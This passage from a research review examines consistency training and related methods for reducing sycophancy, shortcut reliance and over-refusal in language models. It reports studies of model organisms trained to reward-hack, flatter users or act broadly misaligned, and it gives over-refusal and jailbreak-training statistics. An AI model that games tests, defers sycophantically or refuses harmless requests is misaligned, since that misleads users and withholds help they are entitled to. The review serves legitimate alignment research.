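Resist-only training made Mistral much better at keeping right answers but much worse at accepting corrections, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. It didn't even help the larger Llama with wrong answers, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all.

Balanced training improved both of Llama's scores, so a model can learn to resist errors without rejecting corrections. It still lowered Mistral's score on corrections by about six points, though the results varied by about that much between runs.

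The researchers also found that the probabilities a smaller balanced Llama gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted whether it would switch 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded added almost nothing to the prediction. Under Bayes' rule, the model in the example above should also consider how often the speaker is right, which this analysis did not include.

### Over-correction in later studies

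Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured over-correction more directly. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and added a remark from the user that gave the right answer, followed by "I am not sure". They compared several methods on three models of 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the results for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5:

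| Method | Accepted the user's right answer | Answered correctly when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting, no training | 75.2% / 60.9% / 73.3% | 4.2% / 9.3% / 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 35.2% / 27.4% / 46.7% | 20.1% / 23.8% / 21.6% |
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | 47.8% / 35.9% / 50.2% | 28.0% / 31.4% / 37.0% |
| SMART, the researchers' method | 72.1% / 64.8% / 79.6% | 48.4% / 42.6% / 50.3% |

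Fine-tuning the models to disagree made them reject more than half of the valid corrections, and they still gave in to most of the wrong ones. SMART, which rewards each reasoning step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the right answer, did far better on both measures. This again suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

The paper gives no acceptance rate for the untrained models without step-by-step prompting, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The user's "I am not sure" also gives a model some reason to discount the suggestion. Even so, every model had answered these questions incorrectly, and accepting the suggestion would have corrected its answers.

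None of these methods was consistency training. The most direct evidence on BCT and ACT is still the experiment by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, in which correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

Changing a model's activations can have a similar effect without any training. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations, to make Llama 3 8B less likely to agree with users. It tested the model with users who stated opposite views on each topic, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round. On matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, the model's agreement with the two sides fell by 92% and 75%. But its agreement with users who stated well-established facts also fell, by 20%. A test that used only the false statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with those even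 before steering.

### Whether current models accept valid corrections

Frontier models differ greatly in how often they follow a suggestion, whoever makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same suggested answers either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake by the model, and the other half were wrong.

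Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score much better on an ordinary sycophancy test, but it also ignored many valid corrections. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all the corrections and nearly all the errors.

Opus 5 may have been more confident in its original answers, which would justify moving less, so this comparison doesn't prove that it is stubborn. To hold confidence fixed, Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the model the same. Instructions that warned only against deferring to the user made the models follow both users and trustworthy sources less. Across the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

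In two smaller open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights chosen only for their role in sycophancy. General abilities hardly changed, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Deferring to users and learning from other sources therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights. These experiments did not involve consistency training, but they suggest why training against one behavior could easily weaken the other.

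A user can also help without suggesting an answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had four small open models answer exam questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". If a is the model's original accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

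Qwen3-4B's first answers were right 66.0% of the time. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) before its final answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a gain of 5.7 points that is too large to be chance. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, and accuracy fell slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance.

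Lee then used steering to stop the model from giving in. When it had to answer without reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its overall accuracy did not change.

Corrections may be easier to separate from abandoned right answers when a model has room to reason. With short replies, the internal patterns that predicted corrections also helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer, but with long replies they did not. Lee did not test steering on Qwen3-4B with long replies, so it is unclear whether steering would preserve the corrections in that case.

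### When it makes sense to ignore the user

The best defense of strict invariance is that on settled factual questions, a user's bare opinion adds little to what the model already knows. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each. If the same user who is right 70% of the time says B, Bayes' rule raises B only to 0.07. Ignoring the user loses almost no information here, and it keeps the model from being swayed by users who are confidently wrong.

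The update should be smaller still if the user's opinion comes from sources the model has learned from. Bayes' rule as used above assumes the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. If both learned the same myth from the same websites, the user's agreement is not a second piece of evidence.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses similar reasoning to test for sycophancy. It covers 349 claims about the world on which users were unlikely to know anything the models didn't, and leaves out prompts that introduced new evidence. The score measures how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's. At a score of 20, the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's, and at zero it doesn't follow the user's at all. A negative score would mean the model moves away from the user's view, like the model in the last column of the first table.

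In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in ordinary conversation, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. Zero is a good score on these prompts, but it doesn't measure how a model responds when the user does have evidence. Botas and colleagues point out that a patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis isn't being sycophantic.

The defense fails when the model is uncertain, as in the first example, or when the user has information the model lacks. Users' earlier statements can supply such information. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested systems that store information from earlier conversations. When the stored information was correct, it corrected wrong answers in 72 to 87% of cases on a set of moral questions and 38 to 43% on a set of science questions. The same systems also picked up users' mistakes.

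A dog's owner may be the only source of the facts needed to answer a question about it. "Can my dog eat cooked chicken?" normally gets the answer yes, but the answer should change if the owner adds "I think it's no, because my vet found that he's allergic to chicken". The owner's opinion looks just like a cue from BCT's training data, but the allergy that comes with it changes the right answer. Exam questions with a suggested option attached give a model no practice in telling such cues from relevant facts.

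## Making existing misbehaviour more consistent

A model that ignores its users' suggestions relies on its own answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether a dog can eat cooked chicken bones. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) would train it to say yes however the question is framed, because BCT uses the model's response to the clean prompt as the training target, even if that response is wrong.

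Training a model to respond to wrapped prompts as it does to clean ones should help only if the model misbehaves less often on clean prompts. If a model gets 30% of wrapped prompts wrong, the training should lower that rate to about 10% when the model gets 10% of clean prompts wrong, but raise it to about 60% when the model gets 60% of clean prompts wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, which is why they filtered their jailbreak data.

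*Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* (Gautam and Shah) describes a case where the clean responses were good. Gautam and Shah trained three open models to give dangerous advice about extreme sports, always with a system prompt that described the model as giving such advice. The models almost never misbehaved without that prompt, but with it they misbehaved in 28.9 to 40.4% of their answers to general questions. Gautam and Shah then collected about 200 responses given without the prompt and used them as BCT targets with the prompt restored. Misbehaviour fell to almost zero, and it stayed at 3% or less when they paraphrased the prompt.

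Training on majority answers can also reinforce errors. *Flip-Flop Consistency* took the majority across several wordings, while other methods take it across repeated samples from one prompt. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a model trained with repeated samples improved at first, then deteriorated as more and more of its majority answers were wrong. Leaving out the wrong answers kept the training stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly found that training on a model's own signals amplified its existing preference on each problem instead of correcting it. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote can be wrong by chance in a small sample, but also because the model's most common answer is incorrect.

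### Seven methods and four faults

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested what consistency training does to models that already misbehave. They used 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to show a known fault so that researchers can study it. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only works on the known test cases.
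- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows narrow training. These models learned from risky financial advice, then answered 56 open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works only in the training data. In these restaurant reviews, every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The test reviews broke this pattern.
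- The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors.

The researchers then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. Three of the methods, BCT, ACT and multi-view consistency, concern the wording of the prompt. In multi-view consistency, the model answers the same prompt plainly, step by step and in JSON, and is trained on the plain answer only if it agrees with at least one of the other two.

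The other four rely on sampling or self-judging:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and trains on the one the model considers most probable.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response, then trains on the response with the score attached.

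The paper reports 602 runs, but its results tables add up to 682. The total of 602 includes 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined, while the tables show 80 for each.

### Results for BCT and ACT

The changes below are in percentage points, and the starting rates are averages across the model organisms. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 28 combinations of method and fault.

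| Fault | Rate before | Change after BCT (runs that fell) | Change after ACT (runs that fell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −48.5 (19 of 20)* | −55.2 (20 of 20)* |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.5 (19 of 20)* | −17.2 (19 of 20)* |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −13.2 (14 of 20) | +9.5 (6 of 20) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +10.0 (7 of 20) | +18.8 (2 of 20)* |

The significance tests check whether the number of runs that fell differs from the half expected by chance, and don't account for how large the changes were. They also treat the runs as independent, although many started from the same few models. BCT's rise in sycophancy was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.26).

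The large falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment are hard to interpret because the models seem to have lost most of their general abilities. They averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. On GPQA, the BCT and ACT models scored 1.5% and 5.0%, far below chance. The paper's averages by model are much lower than its averages by method, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

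A model in this state may hack less because it can no longer write working code. The damage could also have raised the sycophancy scores, because the judge, GPT-4o, had to label each response as either agreeing with the user or correcting the mistake, including any garbled response that did neither.

With the other five methods, sycophancy fell in only 34 of 134 runs (25%), a share similar to that with BCT and ACT. Emergent misalignment fell in 77 of 120 runs (64%). Reward hacking fell in 72 of 135 (53%), which is close to chance, so the paper's overall finding that consistency training suppresses reward hacking depends heavily on BCT and ACT.

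### Why consistency did not remove the shortcut

Across all seven methods, reliance on the ambiance shortcut fell in about half the runs (86 of 173). BCT and ACT changed it in opposite directions, and neither change was significant.

This result is disappointing for the hope that consistency training will make models drop shortcuts in general. Pres and colleagues list robustness to spurious cues among the properties that consistency objectives could cover. Their framework allows for this, but only if the objective compares prompts that differ in the cue. Multi-view consistency uses the same review in all three formats, so a model that rates every review mentioning ambiance as positive can give the same rating each time and satisfy the method perfectly. The sampling methods don't change the review either.

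Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, change the shortcut itself. A second model rewrites the text once for each value s of the shortcut, and the prediction is the weighted average

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M( τ(x, s) )

Here τ(x, s) is the text edited to have the value s, M is the original model's prediction and wₛ is a weight. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive if it mentions the ambiance and 40% if it doesn't. With equal weights, the average is 65% for both versions, so the mention no longer affects the prediction. Matton and colleagues tested this approach on six language models, and in many cases the results were close to those from fine-tuning on data without the shortcut. But someone has to know what the shortcut is before the second model can edit it.

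Africa and Mani did find that reliance on the shortcut fell in the two largest models, both versions of Llama 3.1 70B. It fell in 9 of 10 runs, by 25.5 points on average. This result is tentative because the runs started from only two model organisms and used only the five methods other than BCT and ACT.

### Picking the highest-scoring response

Some consistency methods generate several responses and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved that if the probability of misbehavior rises with the score, picking the highest-scoring of k responses produces misbehavior at least as often as picking one at random, and the rate never falls as k grows. If the probability falls with the score, picking the highest-scoring response produces misbehavior at most as often as a random pick, and the rate never rises as k grows.

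For example, suppose a response is equally likely to get a high or a low score, and that 60% of high-scoring responses and 20% of low-scoring ones are misbehavior. A random response is misbehavior

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

of the time. With two responses, at least one has a high score 75% of the time, so the better one is misbehavior

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%

of the time. With four responses the figure is 57.5%, and it can never exceed 60%. If high scores went with 20% misbehavior and low scores with 60%, picking the better of two would reduce the rate to 30%. If both rates were 40%, picking would make no difference.

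The proposition is correct but explains little of what happened. When the researchers estimated η for their models, most of the curves were nearly flat. In one typical case, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across the scores, so selecting by score could not have changed it by more than a few points.

The curve for reward hacking in the instruction-tuned Llama 8B had a clearer slope, with the highest-scoring responses hacking less than the lowest-scoring ones. The appendix treats this as a case where selection should increase hacking, but the proposition implies that selection should reduce it. Hacking did fall in that model, by 14.9 points on average.

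Training on a single response also worked about as well as picking the best of several. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced reward hacking by 15 to 22%, depending on the method, while picking the best of 16 reduced it by 7 to 10%. These appear to be relative changes from a starting rate of 22.8%, so even the largest is only about 5 percentage points.

### Training on the model's own responses

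Africa and Mani therefore suggest that the main cause is a distribution shift, meaning that the training responses as a whole differ from those the model would normally give. They define the size of this shift as the average KL divergence between the two sets of responses, but they don't report it for each method. They infer the shift's role from the other experiments.

To separate this effect from the consistency methods, they tested plain self-training. The model gives one response to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next word, and then trains on these responses. The table gives average changes in percentage points for the models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with asterisks as before:

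| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2* |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

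Plain self-training reduced reward hacking more than three of the five methods did, but it did not raise sycophancy on average. Africa and Mani conclude that training on self-generated text accounts for much of the fall in the other faults, and that selecting or scoring responses causes the rise in sycophancy.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Sycophancy rose most with self-refinement and self-rewarding, neither of which picks from several responses. Diverse decoding does pick from several, and average sycophancy fell slightly with it. The contrast with plain self-training also depends on the measure. Sycophancy fell in 30% of the self-training runs, only slightly more than the 25% for the five methods together. In direct comparisons with self-training, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more (p = 0.042), and that test was not corrected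 for multiple comparisons.

Another experiment, in which a separate reward model picked the training responses, provides better evidence for selection. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. The other 18 include any runs with no change, so this count can exaggerate the pattern if some models were already almost fully sycophantic.

### Brittle and coherent faults

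Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which change from one response to the next, and strengthens coherent ones, which stay the same.

Suppose a model hacks 60% of the time, using each of six tricks 10% of the time, and solves the task honestly in one standard way the other 40%. The honest solution is the most common single response, so a method that favors typical responses will train the model towards it. But if a sycophantic model confirms the user's answer 60% of the time in nearly the same words, the method will make it more sycophantic.

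In the researchers' models, sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. The KL divergence between the training responses of two sizes of Llama was also about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model's behavior is across rewordings. The sycophancy test also used only one kind of mathematics problem, so its responses were likely to vary less.

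Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Rewarding models for matching their own majority answers strengthened uniform refusals more than it strengthened varied harmful responses.

The results for the two 70B models are harder to explain. Reward hacking did not fall in any of their ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. To predict the outcome, a developer would need to measure how stable a fault is before training. The theory also implies that plain self-training, which favors the most likely response, should have made the coherent sycophancy worse, but on average it didn't.

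### Base and instruction-tuned models

The rise in sycophancy varied widely across models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, the five methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. In the instruction-tuned version, they lowered it by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that the instruction-tuned model's training with human feedback protects it from this side effect.

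But this comparison covers only one pair of models. Sycophancy became much worse in the base Llama, rising 19.8 points, and that accounts for nearly all of the average rise of about 4 points across the five smaller models. The average rise for the other three, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B, must have been well under one point.

For reward hacking, the average falls were similar in the two versions of Llama, at 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned one. Whatever protected the instruction-tuned model from a rise in sycophancy did not prevent other changes.

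### Harmful requests

Consistency training also made the model organisms help more with harmful requests, though it was not aimed at that behavior. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores such help from 0 to 1, where lower is safer, their average rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterward. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

The appendix contradicts itself about what a higher StrongREJECT score means. Its text treats a higher score as safer and concludes that the training restored safety, while a figure caption and the main text correctly treat the rise as an increase in harmful compliance. Because of the same error, the appendix also claims that the benefits carried over to general safety. Its evidence is that runs in which the original fault fell more tended to have a larger rise in the score, but this correlation (−0.229 between the two changes) shows a weak tendency towards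 more harmful compliance.

BCT had the lowest average score after training, at 0.015. That is not good evidence of safety, because a model that can't answer ordinary exam questions is unlikely to give useful help with harmful ones.

### How the results fit with earlier work

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT generally reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani found the opposite, and attribute this to their starting models. The models in the earlier study usually behaved well on clean prompts, but Africa and Mani's were already sycophantic, so the clean responses used as training targets were often sycophantic too.

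Their example doesn't fit this explanation well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong answer, 14. Since the clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, copying the clean response should make the model less sycophantic, unless the model gets the problem wrong even without the user's suggestion. The loss of general abilities could also explain the rise in sycophancy, because a model that can no longer work out the right answer has little basis for correcting the user.

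The experiment is also a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. The sycophantic models learned the fault from about 20 mathematics problems, repeated ten times in most cases, and then confirmed wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. Sycophancy that develops during ordinary training may be less uniform and depend more on the topic. Africa and Mani acknowledge that artificial faults may not represent natural ones. They recommend correcting coherent faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterward.

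They did not test deceptive models, whose misbehaviour they expect to be coherent. AISI's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists as an open question whether training for consistency without human labels can correct a model that starts out misaligned.

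## Training and testing on prompts that look alike but differ in meaning

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that should get the same answer, so its data never shows where an answer ought to change. The main remedy is to add near-misses, which are prompts that look almost the same but need a different answer. Four variations on "Can my dog eat cooked chicken?" show how this works. Onions are poisonous to dogs, so the right answer to the last one is no:

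| Prompt | Right answer | Model that always says yes | Model that says no only if it sees "bones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is cooked chicken OK for dogs?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "There's cooked chicken left over from dinner, can I give it to the dog?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Can my dog eat cooked chicken in onion gravy?" | No | Yes | Yes |

Both faulty models answer all the rewordings correctly. The question about bones exposes the model that always says yes, but only the question about onion gravy exposes the one that looks for a single word. A near-miss prompt rules out only the shortcuts that give the wrong answer to it, so a thousand near-misses about bones would be less useful than a few about different hazards.

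Several of the more successful remedies already train on prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. Balanced Adversarial Training used antonyms alongside synonyms, Xue and colleagues matched harmful prompts with harmless ones that shared their triggers, and persuasion-balanced training mixed wrong suggestions with right ones.

### Contrast sets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same idea as a standard way to test language models. A contrast set is a group of examples made by editing one test example slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. One set in the paper starts with a true sentence about two matching chow dogs in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or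 the dogs to cats, makes it false.

Ordinary test sets can fail to reveal shortcuts because they share the quirks of the training data. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the words "cat" and "sleeping" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first. This pattern holds in both the training and test examples, so a model that relies on it still scores well. A small edit that changes the correct answer leaves most such quirks in place, so it can expose a model that relies on them.

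Researchers who knew the datasets well wrote contrast sets for ten of them, without looking at how any model would respond. They then counted how often a model got every example in a set right, including the original. These are four of the results:

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
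| DROP, numerical questions about a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| UD English, working out sentence structure | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edited examples were only slightly harder for people. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

The sentence-structure result looks most like excessive invariance. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words after "talks" describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" they describe the demanding. If the model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so only 17.3% of the time. A model that gives the same answer to both versions gets exactly one right, which would explain the shortfall. For film reviews, the same calculation gives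 79%, close to the actual 77.8%.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Edited examples as training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had already trained models on edited examples in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid online workers to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the film's rating from 3 stars to 8. Each review took about five minutes to edit, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

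The edits work by breaking accidental associations between words and labels. In the original reviews, "horror" was more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each edited review kept them but had the opposite label. In the combined data, the words no longer predicted the label, and a simple classifier trained on that data did not rely on them.

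Each cell gives accuracy on original reviews first and edited reviews second:

| Training data | Simple word-based classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited reviews | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

With the same amount of data, using edited reviews in training lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on edited ones. The edited training data also helped on text that no worker had edited. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% with it and 80.0% without it.

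Training on edited examples can also make a model less likely to ignore evidence. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small model to judge sentence pairs from the second sentence alone. It reached 60.2% accuracy after training on original pairs, while always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. In another training set of the same size, most pairs were edited. Workers had rewritten many of the first sentences, so the same second sentence appeared with different right answers, and accuracy fell to 44.0%.

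### What the edits leave out

The process that makes a model ignore "horror" can also make it ignore words that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children are eating something" follows from this. A worker makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, "two" appears equally often in true and false sentences, and the model can learn to ignore it. The model may then accept a sentence about three children.

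In symbols, let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let x₂ be a useful feature that the editors never change. Half the combined data has x₂ with label y, and the other half has the same x₂ with label −y. The average product of feature and label is therefore

½ E[ x₂ y ] + ½ E[ x₂ (−y) ] = 0

A linear model trained on this data gives x₂ no weight, as it would for an accidental association. Joshi and He show that if the edits cover too few of the useful features, the model can perform worse than one trained without edited examples.

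They tested this by training RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of them edited in one particular way, and then testing it on several kinds of edit:

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

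Training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind and worsened it on the others. The figures are averages over five runs that sometimes varied by several points, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the 14-point fall on negation is unlikely to be noise. On BoolQ, however, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. Mixing more kinds of edit also helped RoBERTa generalize to a different dataset of sentence pairs, even when the total number of examples was fixed.

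Edits can create new shortcuts too. Workers often made a sentence false by adding "not", which strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. On examples where the negated sentence did not contradict the other, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Similarly, a model trained on many near-misses about bones might say no to "Can my dog eat cooked chicken with the bones taken out?".

*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) examines a more harmful version of this problem. Classifiers of sexism and hate speech trained on edited examples learn to give weight to words for social groups, so they can flag harmless posts that contain those words, including posts by people reporting abuse.

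### Answers that should differ and answers that should tie

Reward models also benefit from training on both kinds of pair, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* found. The researchers used a separate loss for each kind. With Δ for the difference between the two answers' scores and σ for the function that turns it into a probability, the losses are

- for pairs that should differ, −log σ(Δ)
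- for pairs that should tie, −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The loss for pairs that should differ falls as the better answer's score rises relative to the other's, while the loss for ties is lowest when the two scores are equal (Δ = 0).

The researchers created pairs of answers that should tie by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. For example, two answers about chicken bones are equally useless to someone who wants to change a tire, so they should tie whatever their length or style. This method avoids the need to paraphrase an answer, which may accidentally change its content.

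Ties made by paraphrasing still helped, but ties from unrelated questions did best on a standard benchmark. A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained with ties from unrelated questions chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training. It also beat an earlier method designed for robustness on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change, such as paraphrasing and irrelevant text, without training on any of them.

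### Harmful and harmless prompts in the same style

For refusals, the near-misses are look-alike prompts. Further runs from the training experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* show what harmless prompts add in each style:

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests fulfilled | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
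| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreak-style harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on one style of harmful prompt mainly protected the model against attacks in that style. A model trained on disguised harmful requests still fulfilled 32.1% of plain ones, so it hadn't learned to recognize harm regardless of wording. Only the model trained on all four kinds of data did well on every measure.

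Training on harmless prompts written in the jailbreak style cut unnecessary refusals from 54.8% to 2.8% and raised the success rate of disguised attacks by only 1.5 percentage points. Every run also included general instructions, nearly all of them harmless, but these alone did not prevent the refusals. It is less clear how closely the harmless prompts must match the harmful ones, because no run combined disguised harmful prompts with only plain harmless look-alikes.

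In both styles, the model also fulfilled a smaller share of plain harmful requests when its training data included harmless prompts. These prompts may have helped it identify what makes a request harmful, but these runs also had more training data, which could explain the drop.

*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that training only on harmful prompts, whether plain or adversarial, makes a model refuse too many harmless ones. The evidence for plain prompts is weak, since training only on harmful plain prompts made the model refuse just five more of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

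### Contrastive refinement

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tries to separate harmful prompts from look-alikes before refusal training begins. Its method, contrastive refinement, starts from an account of how training on one prompt affects another. If s(x) is a model's tendency to refuse prompt x, a small training step that raises s(x) changes the score of another prompt x′ by roughly

η ∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)

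Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇s(x) lists how strongly each of the model's weights affects the score. The dot product is large when the two prompts' scores depend on the same weights.

In the toy model of refusal triggers, the score for the fake testimonial request depends on four weights, and "Can you help me create a video?" shares three of them. The video question's score therefore rises three quarters as fast, by 6 while the testimonial request's score rises by 8.

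The researchers estimated a version of this similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were very similar, and ordinary safety training did not change this, so refusals learned on one group kept spreading to the other. Their remedy has two stages:

1. They take 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes and compare the model's activations at a middle layer. Training pushes a harmful and a harmless prompt apart if their cosine similarity is above 0.25, and pulls two prompts of the same kind together if theirs is below 0.75. The layers after the middle one stay frozen.
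2. They fine-tune the model as usual, on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals of harmful prompts.

The separation stage took less than a minute of computing time. The researchers compared the result with the second stage alone, and with a version that simply added the look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. Each cell gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Fine-tuning alone | With look-alikes added | With contrastive refinement |
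|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | 72% / 34% / 59% | 69% / 53% / 59% | 83% / 71% / 85% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% / 95% / 93% | 77% / 95% / 91% | 81% / 94% / 91% |
| MMLU accuracy | 59% / 71% / 61% | 59% / 72% / 60% | 58% / 70% / 59% |

Contrastive refinement made all three models answer far more harmless prompts. Safety changed little for the two larger models and improved for the smallest. The models also made large gains on XSTest, answering 93 to 98% of prompts, but they had been trained on those same 250 prompts. OR-Bench is a better test because its prompts were not used in training.

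General ability declined slightly. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell by 3 to 6 points. GPT-4o-mini preferred responses from the refined versions of the two larger models over those from fine-tuning alone only about 46% of the time. For the smallest model, longer separation training lowered this rate from 51.8% after three passes to 44.3% after five.

The comparison with added look-alikes doesn't show that helpful answers are a weaker remedy. The 250 look-alikes made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data, whereas *WildTeaming at Scale* used about 100,000 harmless prompts.

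The paper's proof that separating activations reduces the similarity between gradients also has an invalid step, which infers A ≤ C from A ≤ B and C ≤ B. The measurements support the claim better, since the estimated similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after the separation stage.

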